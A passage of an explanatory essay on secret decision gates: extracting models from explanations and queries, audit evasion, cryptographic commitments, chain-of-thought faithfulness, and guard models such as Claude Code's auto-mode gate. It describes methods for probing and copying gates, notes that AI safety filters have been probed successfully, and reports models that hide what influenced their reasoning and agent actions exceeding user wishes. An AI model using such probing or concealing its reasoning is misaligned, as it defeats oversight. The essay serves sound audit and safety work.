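Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied explanations based on gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's output would change if each input rose slightly. For a linear score

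$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

raising $x_1$ by one unit always adds $w_1$, whoever the customer is. The gradient is therefore the list of weights, and a single explanation gives away all of them. If the refund score adds 6 points per return without a receipt and half a point per day since delivery, every customer's gradient reads 6 and 0.5. The cheat still needs the threshold, but he can now find it by halving.

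Neural networks take more work because their gradients vary. Milli and colleagues analysed a small network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x, 0)$$

Each hidden unit adds nothing until its weighted sum of the inputs, $A_i \cdot x$, rises above zero. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, then jumps by exactly that unit's weights, apart from the sign. The algorithm uses binary search to find each jump along a random line through the input space, then solves a set of linear equations to get the signs.

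Gradient queries provably recover the whole function with high probability from about $h \log h$ queries, where $h$ is the number of hidden units, ignoring constant factors and assuming that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. Without gradients, recovery takes at least on the order of $dh$ queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The network has $dh + h$ numbers to find, and a gradient supplies $d$ numbers at a time while an ordinary output supplies one. The ordinary outputs here are exact numbers, so a gate that returns only allow or block would reveal less per query than either a gradient or an ordinary output.

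In one set of experiments, a copy of an image classifier for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered images, a common way to make such explanations more readable, made almost no difference.

A shop is unlikely to send customers a gradient, but it might well send a counterfactual. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual can reveal an entire linear rule, including the threshold. Suppose the gate refuses a claim if three times the number of earlier returns plus four times the weeks since delivery exceeds 45. A customer with 10 returns and 10 weeks scores 70. The counterfactual is the nearest point that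 passes, measured in a straight line, which is 7 returns and 6 weeks. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of 3 and 4 give the ratio of the weights, and $3 \times 7 + 4 \times 6 = 45$ gives the threshold.

The result depends on how the shop measures "nearest". If it minimises the sum of the changes instead of the straight-line distance, the counterfactual will usually change only one feature, and Otto and colleagues show that an attacker may need up to $p + 1$ counterfactuals for a rule with $p$ features. This suits the shop, since customers probably also find advice to change one thing easier to follow.

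*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method for exactly copying decision trees and random forests, which are rules built from many thresholds. The attacker requests the nearest input with a different verdict (a counterfactual), splits the input space at that point, and repeats the process in each part. This took far fewer queries than the best earlier method for copying single trees exactly. But conditions that interact can still require many queries. If two features divide the claims like a chessboard, the attacker needs at least one query per square, even with perfect counterfactuals.

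### What an explanation adds

These results all concern explanations that are unusually precise. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that is always unsafe. They argue that studies should measure how much better an attacker does with the explanation than without it, given the same data, method and number of queries. Many studies change several of these at once, so they can't show how much of an attack's success is due to the explanation.

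Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *CUTPURSE*, using models that classify rows of data, such as census or medical records. They replaced parts of a published attack that uses explanations to choose its next queries. One part ranked the features that mattered most, which is fairly close to telling a customer that her return history was the main factor. Choosing features at random worked about as well. Across 30 combinations of datasets and models, one popular type of ranking changed the copy's agreement with the original by an average of −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35.

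The explanation also included the cut-off values that the explanation tool uses to divide each feature into ranges, and these did help, by up to 41 points. By default, the cut-offs come from the data given to the tool rather than from the model, and attackers with similar data could calculate equally useful ones. An improved attack that used no explanations beat the published one by about 7 points on datasets with continuous features.

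So withholding that information would have protected the service very little. But the attackers had the advantage of receiving probabilities as well as verdicts, and they knew what type of model to build. When they had data on only a few of the categories, using the service's own cut-offs instead of theirs added about 5 points. Magara and colleagues also point out that real services rarely offer the kind of counterfactual that the tree-copying method requires.

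The finding that rankings don't help with extraction doesn't show that reason categories are safe from gaming, because a cheat may not want a copy of the model. Knowing that the gate refused his claim because a photo was missing could help him pass next time, even if it would hardly help him predict verdicts on other people's claims.

Returning only a verdict makes a deep neural network slow and difficult to copy, but may not make copying impossible. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method for recovering a network's parameters from its final labels alone, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the method can need exponentially many queries as networks get deeper,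 because some units in trained networks are almost always on and the method has to observe them switching off. They also propose a workaround that copies the network's behaviour except on the very rare inputs that would switch those units off.

### One verdict or many

A customer with one broken pair of headphones cannot use the ten-claim search, because she files only one claim and gets one verdict. If the headphones cost 300 euros and she thinks every limit up to 10,240 euros is equally likely, she expects a 3% chance of refusal, and the verdict reveals only 0.19 bits on average.

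A refusal would be surprising, so it could carry more than one bit of information. If she knew that the gate checked only the price, she could conclude that the limit was below 300 euros, which would give her about 5 bits. But she doesn't know what the gate checks, and even if she did, she couldn't change the price of the headphones.

Otto and colleagues show what a set of verdicts reveals about a linear rule when nobody chose the inputs strategically. Suppose the gate paid a 100-euro claim from someone with one earlier return and refused a 300-euro claim from someone with two. It must then also refuse a 500-euro claim from someone with three, because that claim lies further along the same line. Each extra verdict lets people predict more of the others. With a single refusal and no other information, they can predict only that an identical claim would fail again.

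Honest customers can pool their verdicts, as the volunteers who donated their SCHUFA data did. This is slower than deliberate probing because their claims depend on what they happened to buy. Someone also has to organise it, and few people would do that over a refund.

Withholding reasons hides the policy better from people who can try only once than from people who can try many times, but these groups only partly match cheats and honest customers. An opportunist who lies once about a parcel gets one verdict and learns as little as an honest customer who files one claim. Some honest people get many verdicts, such as an office manager who returns equipment every week and gradually learns what the shop accepts. If most cheats are opportunists, a secret limit may stop a good many of them. If most losses come from organised groups that file hundreds of claims, those groups will soon know the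 limit, while the refused customers still won't.

### When extra claims deter a cheat

Suppose the shop has a 5% chance of catching any dishonest claim, independently of the others, and bans the cheat when it does. If the shop states its limit, he makes one probing claim and has a 5% risk of being banned. If it keeps the limit secret, he makes ten, and his risk is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the shop catches only one dishonest claim in 1,000, the risk from ten claims is about 1%, so keeping the limit secret hardly deters him.

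Another weakness of the refund gate is that it pays a claimant who is searching for its limit whenever his claim falls below that limit, so the refunds may fund his search. But he needs purchases at the right prices, and anyone who checks should find a run of claims for 5,120, 2,560 and 3,840 euros from one account odd.

Detection gets harder if he spreads the claims over accounts that the shop can't link. Oksuz and colleagues note that limits on queries make an attack harder, but that an attacker can divide his queries among several identities. They add that attacks using counterfactuals may need so few queries that they resemble normal use. The best argument for a bare verdict is therefore that it forces a prober to make more attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice him. This only works if the operator is watching and can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

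When attempts are easy and anonymous, withholding reasons slows a determined prober only slightly, and it leaves every honest person who is wrongly refused without an explanation. Returning only a verdict has not been enough to protect AI safety filters from determined probing. An operator in this position would probably gain more from linking accounts or charging a refundable deposit for repeated claims than from withholding reasons.

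The shop could also give a reason without stating the limit, such as "We refused this claim because our records show five returns without a receipt." A cheat who made those five returns already knows about them, so he learns only which condition he failed and that the limit is below five. A bare verdict with a reason category would tell him as much, and he would still have to search for the exact limit. An honest customer who has made only one such return would learn that the shop's records are wrong.

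## Checking a gate that keeps its reasoning secret

A customer who reads "our records show five returns without a receipt" can compare that number with her own receipts. But she can't tell whether those returns led to the refusal. The shop's model may have refused her because of her age, and the shop may have cited the returns afterwards because they were a more acceptable reason. Outsiders can sometimes catch a false reason by comparing cases. Even if no reasons are published, there are ways to check that a gate followed its policy.

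### The bouncer's excuse

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. He can't admit this because it is illegal, so he gives another reason, such as their white shoes. Someone he turns away can confirm that their own shoes are white, but can't see whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes.

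The details of a case, $x$, consist of legitimate features, $x_l$, and features the operator wants to hide, $x_d$, which may be illegal to use, reveal a business secret, or help people game the gate. The gate's real rule, $C$, uses both kinds and returns the verdict $y = C(x)$. A dishonest operator makes up a second rule, $C'$, that uses only the legitimate features and gives the same verdict in this case, $C'(x_l) = y$, and explains $C'$ to the customer instead of $C$.

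A suitable $C'$ always exists. Exactly half of all possible legitimate rules are suitable, because each rule that gives the right verdict in this case has an opposite that gives the wrong one. If the real rule is a decision tree, the operator can build $C'$ by deleting every test of a hidden feature and keeping the branch that the customer's case followed.

Suppose the shop refuses claims above 200 euros from customers over 60, but pays the same claims from younger customers. A customer aged 62 claims 300 euros. The shop leaves the age test out of its explanation and tells her "we refuse claims above 200 euros", which fits both her claim and her refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect this lie from a single explanation.

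But she could detect it by talking to a customer aged 49 who also claimed 300 euros and was paid. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate features but different verdicts. Every rule that uses hidden features has at least one such pair, and no other rule does. The two verdicts are the evidence, so the explanations don't need to contradict each other.

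This reasoning assumes that the gate is consistent and that the testers know all its legitimate features. If the shop changed its policy between the two claims, or reversed some verdicts at random to confuse cheats, it could produce an incoherent pair without hiding anything about age.

### How many pairs a tester needs

To see how easy such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, each labelled as a good or bad credit risk. They treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 profiles and gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn.

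Replacing all four features changed the verdict in 4.25% of cases. When only one feature was replaced, the rate ranged from 0.27% for sex and status to 2.27% for being a foreigner. To have a 99% chance of finding a changed verdict, a tester needs about 106 pairs at the 4.25% rate and about 1,700 at the 0.27% rate. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures of 160 and 2,555. Few individual customers could run that many tests.

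These networks were ordinary credit models, and the hidden features had little influence on them. Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a gate accepts one group $\alpha$ times as often as another, and never accepts someone from the disfavoured group if it would refuse an otherwise identical person from the favoured group. If it accepts the favoured group with probability $P(B)$, the chance that a matched pair gets different verdicts is

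$$P(B)(1-\alpha).$$

A shop that pays 90% of one group's claims and 72% of the other's has $\alpha = 0.8$, the threshold in a US rule of thumb for discrimination. Each pair has an 18% chance of exposing the difference, so 24 pairs are enough for 99% confidence.

Campaign groups test clubs in this way by sending people who differ in only one respect. This testing is harder online, where the operator can limit queries or block accounts that make too many. Testers also need to know which features to vary. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study of Facebook's advertising that observed up to 893 features and found that Facebook's explanations for its adverts were incomplete and sometimes misleading.

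### Audits that the company can see coming

A regulator can test far more cases than a customer can, but the company often knows it is being tested. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that auditors usually have to notify a platform in advance. The platform can then give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get.

Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes a related case, based on internal company documents. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of adverts to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. In one week they found fewer than 100, and none in the last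 four days. Meta denies that this was misleading, saying it had also removed the adverts from its platforms. Even if it did, the searches no longer gave a fair sample of the remaining adverts.

Very few altered answers may be enough to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study audits that compare how often a gate accepts two groups. Suppose an auditor submits 400 claims, 200 from each group, and allows a gap of 5 percentage points. If the real gap is 6 points, the shop fails. But changing one verdict moves a group's rate by half a point, so the shop can pass by changing two. In general, it has to change at least

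$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

verdicts, where $d$ is the real gap, $\varepsilon$ is the gap allowed, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit.

The auditor can include some claims whose real verdict it already knows, for example because it filed them earlier as an ordinary customer. These are called canaries. If the shop changes $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ canaries has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the auditor catches the shop with probability

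$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, this is only about 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which claims the auditor is looking at. The shop first gives verdicts on a larger pool of, say, 2,000 claims. The auditor then collects 400 of those verdicts using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted selection, the shop's computer combines the selection with the whole table without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. With a one-gigabyte table, each lookup takes about 0.12 seconds.

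A larger pool helps mainly because the shop doesn't know which claims the auditor will draw. Even if the gap in the whole pool is just within the limit, the gap in an unlucky draw could exceed it, so a shop that wants to be nearly sure of passing has to change extra verdicts. The larger size alone doesn't help much, because changing 10 verdicts in 2,000 is as hard to spot as changing two in 400.

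In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group was only 8% of the pool, the chance stayed very low even with 50 canaries. The calculations may also overstate the chance of detection, because they assume the company makes enough changes to pass with high probability, and it might need fewer.

An auditor could instead use its own data about which claims deserve payment to check whether the answers look plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible. As long as some set of answers is both fair and plausible, the company can submit that set, even if it gives its customers different answers. The auditor therefore has to keep its comparison data private, for much the same reason the shop gives for hiding its limits. *Exposing the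 Illusion of Fairness* (2025) calls the result an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it.

### When a model's written reasoning is wrong

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and some guard models write explanations on demand. This text may not describe what produced the answer, so an operator who passes it on in good faith could still be giving a false reason.

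Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option, chosen at random from those the model hadn't picked.

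*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models. But the rate can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

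*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) took a more direct approach by inserting thoughts into the models' reasoning. One inserted thought was "I should avoid Lincoln". Such thoughts clearly changed the answers, but the models seldom disclosed them:

| Model | Disclosed a plausible thought | Disclosed an extreme thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

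Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in the same family as Qwen3-8B, disclosed extreme thoughts in 17.9% of cases. If gates behaved the same way, they would be least likely to disclose the reasons that a refused customer would most want to challenge. The puzzle results seem to suggest the opposite, because DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints far more often than helpful ones. A hint in a question may have a different effect from a thought placed in the model's own reasoning.

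It is also debatable what these tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider a fact, and the model might then accurately describe how that fact changed its answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it. That study used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) raises another difficulty, that the result depends on the classifier used to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

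Another kind of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* describes how Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same regardless of what the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

These percentages don't apply directly to a refund gate, because the experiments mostly used quiz questions and puzzles. But the experiments do show that an operator shouldn't assume a model's explanation is true just because it reads well. A gate that only matches claims against fixed rules avoids this problem, because its log can record the rule it applied.

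### Lies and honest mistakes

The bouncer who invents a reason for refusing someone knows the real one, while a shop that passes on a language model's mistaken explanation may believe it. Both mislead the customer, but the remedies are different. Penalties and surprise inspections can discourage an operator from lying. They do less when the operator believes the mistaken explanation, which calls for better explanation methods or a simpler gate.

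An incoherent pair shows that something other than the stated features affected the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the shop knew its model was relying on age.

An operator can mislead people even when each explanation is a correct output of the explanation tool. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that an operator can choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless. The operator could also use one model to decide and another to explain.

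### Committing to a secret policy

Cryptography can stop an operator from inventing a new rule for each customer, even if the policy stays secret. In the law review article *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Kroll and co-authors argued that such tools could help ensure that automated decisions meet legal standards and avoid certain kinds of unjust discrimination. Kroll's technical work of the same title describes a protocol that can show a policy was applied properly even when all or part of it is secret.

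For the refund gate, a protocol of this kind would work as follows:

1. Before it handles any claims, the shop chooses a long random number $r$, combines it with its policy $P$, and publishes a short string, $c = \text{Com}(P, r)$. This is the commitment.
2. A customer files a claim with details $x$, and the gate returns the verdict $y = P(x)$.
3. The shop produces a proof that it knows a policy $P$ and a number $r$ for which $\text{Com}(P, r) = c$ and $P(x) = y$.
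4. The customer's software checks the proof using only $c$, $x$ and $y$.

A commitment has to be hiding, meaning nobody can learn the policy from $c$, and binding, meaning the shop can't find a different policy that fits the same $c$. The random number is needed for hiding. Without it, if the policy were a single limit with 1,024 possible values, a cheat could calculate the string for every value and see which one matched.

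The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. To test her, he puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If she were guessing, she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

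Proofs about a gate use more complicated mathematics. The shop expresses the policy as arithmetic steps and proves that it carried them all out correctly. If the statement being proved is false, the shop has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes verification.

If a shop has to prove its verdicts and explanations against one published commitment to its policy, it can't make up a rule for one customer, because that rule won't match the commitment. It also can't change the policy after a complaint and claim that the new version was in force all along. But the proof doesn't hide the verdict, so a cheat can still find a secret limit by submitting ten claims and seeing which are approved.

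Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) develop a similar idea for markets and auctions, describing how someone can commit to a hidden set of rules and prove that the outcome followed from them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies such proofs to government access to encrypted data, where the rules for granting access may be secret. It proposes records that officials can't backdate and that the public can check without reading them.

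### What it costs to prove an explanation

*ExpProof* extends this method from verdicts to explanations. Yadav and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan and wants to keep its model confidential. The bank commits to the model, then sends the applicant a decision, an explanation, and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.

The explanations come from LIME, a widely used tool. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting decisions. The features with the largest weights in that formula become the explanation.

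A dishonest bank could choose the altered versions to get the explanation it wants. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number, the applicant supplies another, and their sum determines which versions LIME creates. The proof covers the model's decision on every version. It also shows that the linear formula is close to the best possible fit, which takes less work than repeating the whole calculation inside the proof.

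With 300 altered versions, the standard method took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. The proof was about 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that starts from the nearest case with the opposite decision took 4.85 minutes to produce a proof and 0.3 seconds to check it.

These proving times look manageable for a shop. If it refused 170 claims and each proof took 1.5 minutes, one such server could finish all the proofs in a little over four hours. Proving the verdict alone should take less time, since the proof covers one decision by the model instead of hundreds.

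However, the neural networks in these tests were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, so the figures give little indication of the resources needed to prove the decisions of a guard model with billions of parameters. Converting the networks into a form that the proof system could handle also reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the shop followed its policy, but the policy may be unfair. If the shop commits to refusing every claim from customers over 60, it can produce a valid proof for each refusal. A shop could also prove that its policy never uses age, but someone has to decide which properties it must prove. A policy that doesn't use age could still use something closely related, such as the year the customer opened her account.

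The details of the claim may also be false. If the shop recorded another customer's returns under her name, the gate can apply its policy correctly and still wrongly refuse her. She can notice this only if she sees the records used in the calculation. The shop could show her these without showing her the weights or thresholds, although the records would reveal something about what the gate considers.

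Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that *ExpProof* also can't detect a model that its owner has trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. Preventing this would require a proof of how the owner trained the model. Researchers doing early work on such proofs had yet to extend them beyond logistic regression, a simple statistical model, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Even if the model is honestly trained, LIME's explanations are only approximate. Similarly, a proof that a language model wrote an explanation wouldn't show that the explanation was faithful.

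The shop could also get around the system. It might leave awkward claims in a queue and never issue a verdict, so it would have nothing to prove. It might also give different customers different commitments, unless they can all check that theirs match. A commitment is therefore most useful if someone outside the shop keeps a copy and confirms that every claim gets an answer.

### What an auditor needs to see

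An auditor who can examine the policy itself can answer some of these questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model's internal workings, and grey-box access gives them part of this. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data and the developer's own test results. Logs of real decisions fit best in this last group.

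| Access | What an auditor of the refund gate could do | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented claims and compare the verdicts | Rare failures, and answers that only auditors get |
| Logs | Calculate refusal rates for real claims and see which rules fired | Claims that the shop left out or recorded wrongly |
| Model and policy | Read the thresholds and test each part separately | Whether the shop actually uses this version |
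| Development records | Trace errors to the training data and read earlier test results | Problems that nobody wrote down |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the company can't recognise the auditor's queries or doesn't act on them, and Godinot and colleagues show how little the company would have to change.

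Casper and colleagues argue that queries are inadequate even if the company is honest. An AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, and failures that appear only under unusual conditions are easy to miss. Queries also don't let auditors study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, an auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters for verdict-only gates because the operator may need to correct only one of those parts.

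Deeper access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. An auditor with a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to alter the verdict, instead of trying changes blindly. Casper and colleagues give another example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Queries can only produce examples of the chatbot doing this or not doing it. If the model's internal state carried no trace of the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to them. They accept that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

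Operators worry that auditors will leak their models or policies. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or having them work on the company's premises. They compare the second option to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, already common in financial auditing, would add further protection.

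Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that outside audits of the leading proprietary AI systems had mostly relied on queries, and that developers chose which auditors to admit. The law has since moved towards more outside assessment, particularly in the European Union. But Godinot and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe a severe imbalance, in which providers strictly control access to their systems, training data and usage statistics. They list cases in which companies delayed giving researchers data, withheld it, or supplied data with errors.

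If an operator will show its policy to one trusted outsider, it may not need zero-knowledge proofs. The shop could publish a commitment to its policy and another to a log of every claim and verdict, so that it can't rewrite entries later. An auditor, or a judge who sees secret evidence, could then read the policy, check it against the commitment and recalculate a random sample of verdicts. If the shop had departed from its policy in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This takes far less work than proving every verdict, and the auditor can also judge whether the policy is fair. Customers would still have to check the facts recorded about them, since the auditor can't know how many pairs of headphones someone sent back.

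## What reasons change for accuracy, debugging and blocked agents

A gate's written reasoning might be useful for more than auditing. Writing it may improve the verdict, developers can read it to find faults, and an operator can send it to a blocked AI agent so that the agent tries something safer.

The effects of reasons on accuracy, debugging and blocked agents are separate. A shop could have its refund gate write out reasons before each verdict, delete them unread, and keep any gain in accuracy. It could also have the gate decide without writing anything, then generate an explanation for its developers. An experiment on one effect therefore can't establish the others.

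### Reasoning before the verdict

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asks permission first, but users approve 93% of these requests and tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that decides on permission in the user's place. A guard model checks every action except low-risk ones, such as reading a file. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the action again, writes out its reasoning and gives a final verdict.

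| Test | Yes-or-no answer only | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage runs only on calls that the first answer would block, so it can lift blocks but not add them. This means it can't increase false positives or reduce false negatives. It lifted about 95% of the wrong blocks (810 of 850), compared with about 11% of the correct blocks in the set of 52 and 4% in the artificial set.

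Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. The reasoning stage avoids blocking about 810 harmless calls but lets through about one more dangerous one. That is worthwhile unless letting through a dangerous call is nearly 800 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If 100 calls in 10,000 are dangerous, the break-even point falls to about 80 times.

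The 17% rate is about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they may not be typical. The company was also testing its own product on its employees' work. It says the gate is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission requests, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully.

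These figures also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the second stage drops the instruction to err towards blocking. A less cautious yes-or-no gate would presumably also have blocked fewer harmless calls and missed more dangerous ones. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to compare gates with and without reasoning at the same false positive rate.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. At the bank Capital One, the researchers trained two small guard models to check a request against a list of written policies. For each policy, the model chooses whether to reason before giving its verdict. During training, whenever a model chose to reason, the researchers also had it give a verdict on the same request and policy without reasoning.

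By the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a right one wrong in about 17%. For the other model, the figures were 20% and 18%. Reasoning therefore changed the verdict in roughly two cases out of five, but the net gains were only about 6 and 2 percentage points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

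Reasoning slightly improved the finished model's accuracy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a gate catches with the share of its alarms that are right, on a scale up to 100. On their own test set, the better model scored 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 when it always reasoned, but the average time per request rose from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. It also scored 88.2 when it could choose whether to reason, and took 7.5 seconds on average. Reasoning made little difference on easy policies but raised the weaker model's score on hard ones from 21.8 to 44.9. The same automated process produced the training data and this test set, so results might differ on real policies.

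More reasoning can also make a gate worse. The same study ran an OpenAI guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, at three levels of reasoning effort. Raising the effort from lowest to highest reduced its average F1 score over six tests from 90.5 to 82.0 and increased the time per request from 8 to 63 seconds.

The benefit may also depend on how developers train the model. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that writes the best case that a request is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and compares the two before giving a verdict. The researchers trained versions on three datasets and tested each version on all three. With ordinary training, the reasoning version scored below a version without reasoning in eight of the nine comparisons.

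They attribute this to ordinary training, which gives every word equal weight, so the verdict counts for little beside dozens of words of reasoning even though it matters most. When they gave the verdict more weight, the version with reasoning outperformed the one without it in eight of the nine comparisons. They did not try the new weighting on the version without reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning itself.

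### Explanations for developers

Writing reasoning for every request is slow, and developers will read very little of it. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the decision from the explanation. Its gate judges whether a user's request is harmful, whether the AI's response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The gate feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into itself a few times instead of writing out its reasoning, and then gives its verdicts. The largest version does this less than twice on average.

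The largest version of REALGUARD had an average F1 score of 84.91, compared with 83.95 for GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that writes its reasoning before its verdict. REALGUARD took 57 milliseconds per request, while GuardReasoner took 792. On a separate set of prompts designed to mislead guard models, REALGUARD did slightly worse, scoring 92.6 against GuardReasoner's 93.6.

These results suggest that a gate can be accurate without leaving any readable reasoning behind. The operator of such a gate has no original reasoning to disclose or withhold, and can only produce an explanation of the verdict. The results don't show that written reasoning is useless, because Liu and colleagues built their gate from GuardReasoner, which had already learned from written reasoning.

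In REALGUARD, a second, smaller model explains the gate's verdict when asked, using the conversation and the gate's internal states. This takes another 245 milliseconds. If developers asked for explanations of one verdict in 100, the average time per request would rise only from 57 to about 59 milliseconds.

A language model acting as judge rated 87.73% of the explanations acceptable. To check the judge, the researchers had people rate 386 explanations by the same criteria, and their acceptability ratings matched the judge's 94.8% of the time.

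Even a perfect judge of acceptability would not measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the gate reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues also trained an explainer that read the conversation but had no access to the gate's internal states, and the judge still accepted 83.75% of its explanations. Access to the internal states raised that share by only four percentage points.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision. In one of their examples, a user misspells the heart drug digoxin and asks whether it is fatal. The AI replies that it isn't, although an overdose can kill. The gate classifies this response as harmless, and the explainer justifies the verdict by saying that the response gives factual information. A developer who read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

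ARBITER's reasons are easier for developers to test. When it blocks a request, it lists the words or phrases in the request that it treats as evidence of harm. Suppose it blocks "How do I kill a frozen program?" and lists "kill". The developer can replace "kill" with "close" and run the gate again. If the request now passes, the gate was probably reacting to the word regardless of context.

Islam and colleagues use a similar test to measure faithfulness. They delete the cited phrases from a request and measure how much the gate's estimated probability of harm falls. For $N$ requests, the average fall is

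$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i^0 - p_i^c),$$

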